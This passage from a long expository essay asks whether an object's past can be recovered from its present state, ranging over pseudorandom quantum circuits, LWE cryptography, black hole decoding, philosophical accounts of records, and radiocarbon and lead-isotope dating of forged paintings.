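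The Wolfram Physics Project's *A Class of Models with the Potential to Represent Fundamental Physics* suggests that this kind of difficulty is common. It argues that a reversible system can "encrypt" its starting conditions so well that no computationally feasible measurement could reconstruct them, and that feasibility is therefore a sensible guide to which coarse-grainings are reasonable. The argument is informal, but there is now a proof for one family of quantum systems, given an assumption from cryptography.

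### Shallow circuits that look completely random

A quantum circuit applies a unitary U to n qubits through layers of simple operations, and the number of layers is the circuit's depth. A Haar-random unitary, drawn uniformly from all the unitaries on n qubits, scrambles most thoroughly. Nearly all of these unitaries require a depth that grows exponentially with n, so nobody could build one for a large system.

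A pseudorandom unitary is a practical substitute for a Haar-random one. It is drawn at random from a family of circuits that run efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. No efficient experiment can distinguish it from a Haar-random unitary, even if the experiment applies U many times with any other efficient operations in between.

Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang (2024), in *Random unitaries in extremely low depth*, build one from small pieces.

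1. Divide a line of n qubits into patches of ξ qubits each, where ξ grows slightly faster than log n.
2. Apply a random block to patches 1 and 2 together, another to patches 3 and 4, and so on.
3. Apply a second layer of blocks, shifted by one patch, to patches 2 and 3, patches 4 and 5, and so on.
4. Choose every block independently from a family that is already pseudorandom on 2ξ qubits.

The result is pseudorandom on all n qubits, although its depth is only a power of log n. The proof depends on joining two blocks that overlap. Let one act on regions A and B and the other on B and C. If the blocks match truly random unitaries to within errors ε₁ and ε₂ in any experiment that uses them k times, the combination matches a random unitary on all three regions to within ε, where

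1 + ε ≤ (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂)(1 + 5k²/2^|B|)

and |B| is the number of qubits in the overlap. For 1,000 uses and an overlap of 40 qubits, the last term adds an error of only about 5 in a million. Each extra qubit in the overlap halves it. Repeating the step along the line joins all the blocks into one.

A shallow classical reversible circuit can't imitate a random permutation. Suppose two strings of n bits differ only in the first bit, and both go through the circuit. The first bit can influence only nearby bits, so in a circuit on a line with depth below n/4, at least three quarters of the output bits are identical. A random permutation would produce two unrelated strings, so an observer could immediately distinguish it from the circuit.

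In the quantum circuit, influence spreads no further, but the observer can't see where it stops. Measuring one quantity can rule out measuring another. For example, a qubit's spin can be measured as up or down, or as left or right. If the canvas's origin determines whether the spin points left or right, a vertical measurement gives up or down with equal probability in both cases and reveals nothing about the origin. Physicists say the two spin observables do not commute.

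A single qubit is easy to check along each axis, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. On m qubits there are 4^m − 1 basic observables of this kind (products of spin measurements), and measuring every qubit vertically reveals only 2^m − 1 of them. If the information were in one of them chosen at random, the chance of reading it would be

(2^m − 1)/(4^m − 1) = 1/(2^m + 1),

or about one in a trillion for 40 qubits. Schuster and colleagues attribute the speed of the scrambling to this abundance of non-commuting observables.

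Suppose such a circuit has acted on one of two orthogonal starting states, one with the original and one with the replica. The final states are still orthogonal, so some measurement would tell them apart with certainty. But no efficient experiment can distinguish either from a random state, so none can distinguish them from each other, even if the investigator has every qubit and many copies of the final state.

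The investigator doesn't know which U acted. If they did, they could apply U⁻¹ and read the answer. In a real gallery the basic laws are the same everywhere, but how they affect a canvas depends on details of the air and walls that nobody has recorded. Those details would play the part of a cryptographic key.

Being able to reverse U also helps an investigator who doesn't know what U is. Schuster and colleagues consider someone who wants to know whether a circuit has only short-range interactions or also a few weak long-range ones. The task is infeasible if they can only run U, but easy if they can also run its reverse, because the echo method Google's team used on its chip then shows whether a disturbance to a distant qubit has reached the other end.

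### States that only look thermal

A hot gas in equilibrium is the standard example of a system that no longer shows where it came from. Quantum mechanics also has a stricter criterion, called deep thermalization. When someone measures part of a system, the state of the rest must look like a random quantum state.

*Fast pseudothermalization* (Lee, Kwon and Cho, 2024) gave shallow circuits for states that have little entanglement but look random to an efficient observer. Each state is a superposition of a relatively small random set of bit strings, with random plus and minus signs. But a partial measurement can reveal that such a state isn't truly random. Suppose the set has 1,000 strings of 40 bits. If someone measures 20 of the bits, the result matches only one string about 99.9% of the time. The other 20 bits then have definite values, whereas in a truly random state they would still be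 in a complicated superposition.

Chakraborty, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Fast computational deep thermalization*, found states that also pass this test. They start with an equal superposition of all n-bit strings, then change the signs of some strings using two layers of overlapping "bricks", arranged like Schuster and colleagues' blocks. Each brick uses a pseudorandom function of the few bits it covers. Measuring some of the qubits fixes part of each function's input, but the function of the remaining bits still looks random. So for nearly every way of dividing the qubits, the leftover state looks random, even to an observer with many copies of it.

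A random state of a million qubits has about 500,000 bits of entanglement between its two halves. In Chakraborty and colleagues' states, the entanglement grows only as (log₂ n)² for n qubits, which is about 400 bits for a million qubits if we ignore constant factors. Each state was produced by a short recipe and still depends on it, but no feasible test can detect the recipe. So we can't conclude that a system's history is gone just because the system passes every practical test for equilibrium.

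### Does the assumption still hold?

Schuster and colleagues assume that no quantum computer can solve a problem called learning with errors (LWE) in subexponential time. The problem is to find secret numbers from equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17, so that multiples of 17 count as 0. Someone publishes

2s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 8 and 4s₁ + s₂ ≈ 16.

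The exact answers are 7 and 0, so each published answer is off by 1. Solving the equations as if they were exact gives s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 0, which is wrong. With two unknowns and a few more equations, trying all 289 pairs would soon find the secret. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many combinations to try, and ordinary algebra magnifies the errors until the result is useless.

This assumption is worth checking again, because results in 2026 overturned some beliefs about what is hard to compute. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Its algorithm counts all the solutions in subexponential time, and the proof comes with a version for the proof checker Lean, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Anthropic has also published a proof against the hypothesis,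 with a Lean version, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

In August, Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire the quantum algorithm for factoring, announced a fast quantum algorithm that would have solved LWE. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes how Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim nine days later. Simon's algorithm records a list of numerical labels but uses only about the top third of each label's digits. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that what it keeps is almost useless for finding the secret, so no better analysis could make the algorithm work. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but the refutation still holds.

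On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, found with unreleased Claude models. These relatives of LWE use equations with extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* summarizes a review by outside cryptographers. The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a power of the problem's size. It can't break current encryption, because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest standard keys. It also doesn't work on plain LWE. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says that three companion papers raised its confidence in the unstructured problems.

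So no one has publicly shown that the assumption about plain LWE is false. The best known attacks on the underlying geometric problems also remain slow. Hhan's (2026) new algorithm for finding the shortest vector in an n-dimensional grid, in *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in $2^{n/2+o(n)}$ Time*, still takes exponential time. But the blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made other cryptographic discoveries that they haven't published, so it would be unwise to treat the question as settled.

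The theoretical support for LWE is also weaker than the assumption. Aggarwal and Jin (2026), in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD*, point out that even if the underlying geometric problems take exponential time, the classic proofs guarantee only a subexponential time for LWE. This need not ruin the construction. Treat the size of the LWE problem as equal to the patch size ξ, and suppose someone finds an attack that takes 2^√ξ steps. If the patches have (log₂ n)³ qubits, breaking a block takes

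2^((log₂ n)^1.5)

steps, which still grows faster than any power of n. The circuit is deeper than before, but its depth is still a power of log n.

A quasi-polynomial attack on plain LWE would be much worse. If it took 2^((log₂ ξ)²) steps, an efficient observer could break patches of that size, and we would no longer have a proof that shallow circuits hide anything. Chakraborty and colleagues' states have a wider margin of safety because they can be built from any function that is easy to compute but hard for a quantum computer to invert.

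### Do ordinary objects behave like this?

These results show that no efficient observer can recover the past of certain systems that people designed to hide it. None of the results is about paint or air.

Cui, Schuster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random unitaries from Hamiltonian dynamics* that ordinary forces cannot produce a pseudorandom unitary, however long they act. Nearly all forces in nature involve only a few particles at a time, and an observer can use this in a simple test to tell the result from a truly random unitary.

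1. Prepare two identical copies of a system, with each particle in a simple random state of its own.
2. Let both copies evolve under the same unknown forces for the same time.
3. Pick a random observable that involves only a few neighboring particles, and measure it on both copies.
4. Repeat, and count how often the two results agree.

The results would agree about half the time under a truly random unitary, but they agree more often under ordinary forces. This is because the random starting state usually has energy above or below the average, and since energy is conserved, that difference must still show up in small groups of particles at the end. Cui and colleagues also find that the system can lose this protection and become pseudorandom in a short, fixed time if each interaction may involve a number of particles that grows slightly faster than log n.

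This result doesn't make an object's history easy to read, because the test detects energy conservation, and two canvases with different origins can have the same energy. Cui and colleagues leave open whether ordinary forces can produce pseudorandom states, a question more relevant to provenance.

*Hardness of recognizing phases of matter*, by Schuster, Kufel and colleagues (2026), proves that identifying a state's phase can take a time that grows exponentially with the distance over which its parts are correlated. This leaves a similar gap, because the proof concerns the worst cases, and the paper itself points out that people easily recognize liquids, solids and magnets. A canvas may likewise have some facts about its past that are easy to read and others that no feasible computation could extract, but nobody has shown which facts are which.

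### Decoding a black hole's radiation

Black holes present both obstacles. Physicists suspect that black holes scramble information as fast as anything in nature can, and while a black hole is evaporating, part of the state is in the radiation and the rest is still inside.

In 2013 the physicists Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden asked how hard it would be to decode the radiation from an old black hole. They were responding to a thought experiment. If information escapes, a newly emitted particle should be entangled with the earlier radiation. If space at the horizon is smooth, the same particle should also be entangled with a partner just inside. Quantum theory doesn't allow full entanglement with both. An observer could apparently expose the contradiction by extracting the first partner from the radiation and then jumping into the black hole to look for the second.

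Harlow and Hayden argued that the observer would not have enough time. They linked a general method for the extraction to problems that computer scientists believe even quantum computers can't solve quickly, and estimated that it would take a time exponential in the hole's entropy. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷, so the decoding time has an exponent of roughly 10⁷⁷. The hole evaporates in about 10⁶⁷ years, long before the observer would finish.

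The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later gave a simpler version based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Leaving out the quantum part, it works like this. The hole contains a random string x. The radiation contains f(x), where f is a one-way function that never sends two strings to the same value, together with a random string s and a random bit a. The next particle to come out carries the bit

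b = a + s·x (mod 2),

where s·x counts the places in which both strings have a 1. If x = 110, s = 101 and a = 0, there is one such place, so b = 1. The radiation fully determines b, since f(x) determines x. But a general method of predicting b from the radiation would also invert f. In the three-bit world, losing z removed the information about the canvas completely. Here the information is all present in the radiation and is still of no use to anyone with limited time.

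Later work has made the argument stronger and more precise. In 2020 Isaac Kim, Eugene Tang and John Preskill argued that if the radiation is pseudorandom, no efficient operation on it can noticeably disturb the part of the hole's interior that the radiation encodes, as long as the remaining hole is large. In 2022 Zvika Brakerski proved that decoding the radiation is hard, in a suitably general sense, if and only if certain kinds of secure quantum cryptography are possible. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on LWE alone. But these results concern general families of quantum states, and real black holes might have special structure that makes them easier to decode.

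Some versions of the task are easy. In 2017 Beni Yoshida and Alexei Kitaev found an efficient way to recover a small diary that someone throws into an old black hole. Their method requires knowledge of the hole's dynamics and a quantum memory that was fully entangled with the hole, in a known way, before the diary fell in. Harlow and Hayden argued that preparing such a memory from real radiation is infeasible.

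The other easy case is a black hole that has evaporated completely, if the evaporation is unitary. Nothing is left inside, so someone who had caught all the radiation without disturbing it and knew the dynamics could run the process backwards in about the time it took. But they would have to surround the hole before it began to radiate, because any light that got past them would be as far out of reach as the light from the painter's window.

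## How do people recover an object's history in practice?

Conservators date a landscape painting by thinking of ways it could have come about, working out what traces each would have left, and looking for those traces. They don't start from the painting's present state and run it backwards in time. Wallace, in *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis*, calls this kind of reasoning historical inference and distinguishes it sharply from retrodiction.

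Retrodiction does have uses. If a Greek historian of the fifth century BC mentions an eclipse, astronomers can date it by running the equations of the solar system backwards, much as they run them forwards to find the eclipses of the next century. Wallace regards this as an exception. The laws that describe drying paint or melting ice are irreversible and lead from many pasts to one present, so investigators guess a past, run it forwards, compare the result with what they find, and try again. In the Bayesian version, they give each possible past a a prior probability and update it on the present evidence w:

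Pr(a | w) = Pr(w | a) Pr(a) / Σ Pr(w | a′) Pr(a′),

where the sum covers every past a′ under consideration. The laws supply only Pr(w | a), the forward probability.

Stradis, in *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*, retells an example from the philosopher David Albert. Someone walks into a warm room, finds a half-melted block of ice, and wants to know whether it was a quarter melted or three-quarters melted ten minutes ago. The priors are about equal, because both kinds of block are about equally common in warm rooms. But a quarter-melted block can easily be half melted ten minutes later, while a three-quarters-melted one practically never refreezes. The person can therefore infer that the block was a quarter melted without knowing the position of any molecule.

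Running an incomplete quantum state backwards gives a false past, as it did for the curator who knew only one branch. Wallace's example is a radioactive particle that has sat on a desk without decaying. If we run Schrödinger's equation backwards from the undecayed state alone, we get a decay in reverse, with radiation converging from outside to form the particle. The complete quantum state also contains terms in which the particle decayed at various past times, and these have exactly the sizes and phases needed to cancel the false history. Forward inference doesn't need such terms if the starting state is simple. Wallace therefore argues that the early universe must have been free of delicate correlations between its parts, and that irreversible laws work because of this more than because of the early universe's low entropy.

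### Albert's ready states

In Albert's example, a billiard ball that was rolling ten seconds ago is now at rest, so it must have hit something in between. Suppose it shares a frictionless table with fourteen others. To discover the collision by retrodiction, an investigator would need the present position and velocity of every ball, which comes to 60 numbers. But an investigator who knows the ball is now at rest can infer the collision from one more bit of information, that it was moving ten seconds ago.

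This inference goes from two known times to a third between them. Albert calls the earlier known state the ready condition. Likewise, a page in a gallery's stock book must have been blank earlier for an entry on it to be evidence that a clerk wrote something. Even an unchanged object can be a record. If Albert comes home to find the apartment as messy as it was that morning, the mess is evidence that nobody came in and cleaned it while he was out.

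The collision also constrains the present state of the table. In a footnote, Albert argues that if the laws are deterministic and obey Liouville's theorem, a fact about the past constrains the present exactly as much as it constrained the past. But this constraint usually consists of correlations among all the balls that are far too complicated to interest people, and the ready condition lets an investigator ignore them.

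Knowing that the ball was moving requires another record, which needs an earlier ready condition of its own, and so on. Albert ends this regress with the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. Without it, we would have to spread probability evenly over all the microstates that match what we see today. A book about the Roman Empire would then be far more likely to have formed by chance from molecular chaos than to descend from a real empire. Redundancy, such as more books and ruins, makes records reliable only if the universe had an orderly beginning, because otherwise the extra records would most likely be products of chance too.

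### Huggett's and Stradis's objections

People read records long before anyone had heard of the past hypothesis. Huggett (2014), in *Reading the Past in the Present*, accepts that this alone doesn't refute Albert, whose procedure is an idealization meant to cover everything anyone could know about the past. Huggett objects instead that the procedure leaves some of that knowledge out.

Suppose an ice cube falls through a board of pins in a sealed room, lands in the leftmost of several beakers, melts and evaporates. No coarse feature of the room now shows where it landed, but someone who watched still knows. Albert allows for this by counting the observer's brain as part of the present evidence. Huggett replies with a simple robot that stores an exclamation mark in an empty register whenever it sees one. If the register had already contained the mark, the robot would report a sighting that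 never happened. Even the robot's exact microstate may not show whether the sighting happened, because the robot has interacted with its surroundings and nobody can work out its past from its own state alone. The robot remembers correctly because its design relies on the register having been empty, not because it infers this from another record.

Huggett argues that people learn the ready conditions of other records by generalizing. They learn, for example, that fresh snow is smooth and that new car bumpers have no dents. Things of one kind tend to start out alike and end up different, so a conservator who has never seen a particular canvas before still knows that it was once bare. This explains how people avoid the regress in practice. Huggett leaves open why things start out more alike than they end up, and the past hypothesis may be part of the answer.

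Stradis objects that we can infer too little about what happened from a ready condition. If smooth sand now has a foot-shaped dent, something pressed on it, but knowing the sand was smooth doesn't help us decide between a walker and a spacecraft with foot-shaped landing gear. The account also doesn't explain why a photograph is a record and a random piece of cloud is not, since the cloud also had an earlier state that someone might have recorded. And the ready condition can come later than the event. An astronomer can photograph an ancient supernova on film made long after the star exploded, as long as the film is ready before the light arrives. For the same reason, a laboratory can build an instrument today to measure carbon that a flax plant absorbed in 1889.

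Stradis also argues that the explanation Albert shares with the philosopher Barry Loewer is circular. They hold that the universe's low-entropy beginning leaves only a few probable coarse histories between then and now. Stradis replies that the early macrostates were small, so different microstates were less likely to pass through the same ones. Instead, the records we have today narrow down the past, and those records are what Albert and Loewer set out to explain.

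Stradis prefers to start from correlations. Suppose footprints (A) and beach towels (B) tend to turn up together. Usually an earlier event C, such as the arrival of a walker, makes both more likely. C mediates between them in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because once we know whether C happened, seeing a footprint gives us no further information about towels. Later events don't play this role. A single footprint has this structure too, because one foot displaced thousands of grains together. Stradis attributes the pattern to the absence of conspiratorial correlations in the universe's initial state. This is close to Wallace's view, but Stradis still needs the past hypothesis to rule out chance fluctuations. This account fits laboratory work better than Albert's, because authentication depends on knowing which causes produce which traces.

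### How much can coarse evidence reveal?

Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, measure how well someone can infer a system's starting state from one later observation. They call this retrodiction, but it is historical inference in Wallace's sense, because it applies Bayes' theorem to forward probabilities. Their main result is

⟨S_R⟩ = ⟨S_T⟩ − (S_t − S_0).

- S_0 is the entropy of the prior distribution, or how uncertain the start is before anyone observes the system.
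- S_t is the entropy of the distribution that the prior evolves into by time t, or how uncertain the outcome is before anyone looks.
- ⟨S_T⟩, the average transition entropy, is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the start.
- ⟨S_R⟩, the average retrodiction entropy, is the uncertainty about the start for someone who knows the outcome.

The proof takes one line. S_0 + ⟨S_T⟩ and S_t + ⟨S_R⟩ are both the total uncertainty about start and outcome together, added up in different orders.

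If two starting states are equally likely, S_0 is 1 bit. Under a reversible law with exact observation, ⟨S_T⟩ = 0 and S_t = 1, so ⟨S_R⟩ = 0 and the start is certain. If both states end at the bottom of a bowl and the model contains nothing else, ⟨S_T⟩ = 0 and S_t = 0, so ⟨S_R⟩ = 1 bit and the observation is useless. In Sober and Steel's noisy two-state system, ⟨S_T⟩ is about 0.192 bits and S_t is almost exactly 1, so ⟨S_R⟩, the remaining uncertainty about the start, is about 0.192 bits.

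In equilibrium, S_t = S_0, so knowledge of the past fades exactly as fast as knowledge of the future. If entropy has risen since the start, ⟨S_R⟩ is smaller than ⟨S_T⟩, and it is easier to infer the start from the outcome than to predict the outcome from the start. A low-entropy start therefore helps us infer the past even when nobody can observe microscopic detail.

Whether a system forgets its start depends on the forces acting on it. Rupprecht and Vural consider N particles released from one unknown point and jostled by heat. Let D be the diffusion constant and k the steepness of the surrounding slope. With no prior information about the point, their solutions give these variances for the best estimate of it:

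| Surroundings | Variance of the estimate | Value for N = 5, D = k = 1, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 2Dt/N | 1.2 |
| Bowl | (D/kN)(e^(2kt) − 1) | 80 |
| Hilltop | (D/kN)(1 − e^(−2kt)) | 0.2 |

On flat ground the error grows steadily, and in a bowl it grows exponentially, because every particle ends up near the bottom wherever it began. On a hilltop it never exceeds D/(kN), because the slope carries particles apart and small differences in where they started soon become too large for thermal jolts to obscure. If an investigator has some prior information, the uncertainty in the first two cases stops growing at S_0, where the observation adds nothing.

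The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number X between 0 and 1 with rX(1 − X). For small r, all starting values converge on one number, so the outcome reveals nothing about the start. At a somewhat larger r, the map alternates between two numbers, and an observer who sees which one appears after a known number of steps can tell which half of the starting values it came from. Each further doubling of the cycle adds another bit of information about the start. Rupprecht and Vural therefore find that the start is easiest to infer around r = 3.57, where chaos sets in. Chaos prevents calculations that need every digit, but at the edge of chaos, coarse observation can still distinguish between groups of starting values.

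### Carbon from nuclear tests

Nuclear tests sorted the world's plant material into groups in much the same way. About one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, a radioactive form with a half-life of 5,700 years. Flax, cotton and linseed plants absorb it from the air until harvest. *The potential of radiocarbon analysis for the detection of art forgeries* (Hajdas, Calcagnile and colleagues, 2022) reports that hydrogen bomb tests nearly doubled the natural level of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the peak around 1964.

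Laboratories compare a sample's carbon-14 with a standard and report the ratio F. A value above 1 indicates carbon from nuclear bomb tests. A value below 1 converts to a radiocarbon age of −8033 ln F years before 1950, which a calibration curve converts to calendar dates.

This record is highly redundant. A milligram of carbon contains about 50 million carbon-14 atoms, and threads from the same harvest all have practically the same F. Rearranging the atoms doesn't change F. Counting about 110,000 of the carbon-14 atoms is enough to reduce the statistical error to 0.3%.

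Defendants have argued in court that laboratories might disagree, so Hajdas and colleagues sent samples of the same materials to Zurich, Debrecen and Lecce. For cotton paper bought in 2018, the combined result was F = 1.0175 ± 0.001, which corresponds to a harvest between 2016 and 2018. (It also matches 1955, when atmospheric carbon-14 was rising, but the purchase date excludes that.) Radiocarbon dating is much less precise for older material. A page dated 1561 had a radiocarbon age of 300 years, and a page dated 1624 had one of 374. The younger page looks older because the natural level of carbon-14 has varied, but after calibration both results agree with the printed dates. A textile, a postcard and a parchment all had radiocarbon ages of about 145 years, which could mean almost any date from the late seventeenth century to the middle of the twentieth, so the method can't distinguish an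 object made in 1890 from one made in 1750, although it can distinguish it from one made in 1965.

That was enough to expose a supposed Fernand Léger painting as a fake. Differences in the fibers and pigments had not settled the case, but according to the physics journal EPJ A, the canvas had the carbon-14 level of 1959, four years after Léger died.

A forger can avoid this by painting on an old canvas, and Hajdas and colleagues concede that radiocarbon cannot detect the reuse. But the oil in the paint comes from seeds, so radiocarbon can date their harvest. In *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, Hendriks, Hajdas and colleagues (2019) tested the canvas and the paint of a painting attributed to the nineteenth century, using samples of less than half a milligram. Physics Today's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* identifies it as a known fake by Robert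 Trotter. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the canvas could date from between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, but the seeds grew in 1958–1961 or 1983–1989. There are two ranges because the radiocarbon level in the atmosphere was the same in both periods, first as it rose and then as it fell.

Even a correct date for the canvas is only the earliest possible date for the painting. Nasjonalmuseet's *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas*, a study of 18 works in the Norwegian national collection, notes that several years usually pass between the harvest and the finished picture. Restoration can also distort the result. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment* warns about synthetic resins in varnish and retouching. Products made from petroleum contain no carbon-14, so they make a sample look older. If 11% of the carbon in a paint sample came from petroleum, an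 F of 1.10 would fall to 0.98 and the bomb carbon would seem absent. Laboratories wash samples in solvents to prevent this.

A forger can pass both tests by using old oil as well as old canvas, and may soon not need old materials at all. Fossil fuel emissions have diluted the carbon-14 in the air back to near its natural level, so Hajdas and colleagues expect new plant material to look as if it grew before 1950. A copy made last year with fresh linen and fresh oil might pass a test that would have caught one made the same way in 1985.

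### Lead ores and owners' papers

Other isotopes can show where a material came from. Many nineteenth-century painters used lead white, and the ratio of lead-206 to lead-204 in this pigment depends on the ore. Uranium in the rock slowly decays into lead-206, while no decay process produces lead-204. Smelting barely changes the ratio. It is about 16.0 in lead from Broken Hill in Australia, where mining began in the 1880s, and roughly 18 to 19 in many European ores. Instruments can measure it to within 0.1%, which is easily precise enough to tell these two sources apart. If a picture supposedly painted in 1850 contained Broken Hill lead, the date would be wrong.

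This trace is also highly redundant, since a microgram of lead contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ atoms. But a precise ratio doesn't always identify one place, because different mines can have similar ratios and manufacturers mixed their lead. A ratio of 17.2 might come from a single ore or from a blend of Australian and European lead. A forger can also defeat the test by making pigment from old lead.

Documents of custody, such as receipts, stock books and exhibition labels, can be far more precise than either method because they may give the exact day of a sale and the names of the people involved. They can also record facts that no examination of the object would reveal. In one of Albert's examples, a sign on a box of gas carries a trustworthy microscopist's report of where molecule 2874 was a moment earlier. A reader learns more about that molecule from the sign than they could from the coarse state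 of the gas.

A chain of custody is more fragile than a document that exists in several copies, because losing any one link breaks it. If each of eight changes of owner has a 95% chance of leaving a genuine paper that survives, the chance of a complete chain is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The papers also have to belong to the canvas they accompany. If a thief swaps an original for a copy of the same size, every receipt remains accurate but now accompanies the wrong object, and nobody can detect the swap from the receipts unless one includes a detail such as a photograph of the weave.

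An object's documents can be easier to forge than its chemical makeup. In the 1980s and 1990s, John Drewe sold pictures that the painter John Myatt had made in the style of well-known modern artists. Drewe planted false documents in the archives of London museums, so researchers who checked a picture's history there found records that seemed to confirm it. These documents all came from a single source, just as the stock-book entry and the family memory both came from one dealer's lie.

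### From a test result to a credence

Suppose a museum is offered another landscape dated 1890 and, judging by its style and papers, is 60% confident that it is the original. A laboratory tests the oil in the paint and finds no bomb carbon. The museum needs two forward probabilities, and we can assume plausible values for both.

An original would give this result 98% of the time, with the other 2% allowing for later retouching that the laboratory mistook for original paint. Among forgeries, suppose that 70% contain detectable bomb carbon, 15% predate it, and 15% contain old or very recent oil. A forgery would then pass 30% of the time. The prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the new odds are

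1.5 × 0.98/0.30 = 4.9,

which is a credence of about 83%. For the museum's agent in the earlier swap example, this would raise the lowest acceptable payment for the canvas from 48 to about 66.

If the laboratory had found bomb carbon, the odds would have been 1.5 × 0.02/0.70 ≈ 0.043, or a credence of about 4%. A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because originals rarely fail and many forgeries pass.

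Repeating the test on another flake of the same paint would add very little, because if a forger used old oil that passed once, it will pass again. Multiplying the odds by 0.98/0.30 a second time would raise the credence to 94%, but this wrongly treats the two results as independent given the canvas's origin. A test of something else, such as the lead, could add more.

### Where only the encoding is left

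Each of these methods uses a record in Mason's sense, one that survives noise, so nobody has to know the microstate of the canvas or catch the light that left the studio. A record doesn't have to be visible. Huggett points out that the ice cube might have left mineral traces in its beaker that are too faint to see but that chemical analysis could detect. The chemist would be magnifying a small local difference, which doesn't require reconstructing the motion of the vapor.

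If someone then washes the beakers and the observer forgets, the chemist has nothing left to magnify, and only the microscopic encoding still determines where the cube fell.

A perfect replica puts a museum in the same position. If the workshop's copy matches the original in every test on the canvas, any test result is equally likely for either painting. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by Bayes' theorem the tests leave the museum's confidence unchanged. Once the outside records are gone as well, a museum that was 60% confident it had the original before the tests will still be 60% confident after them.
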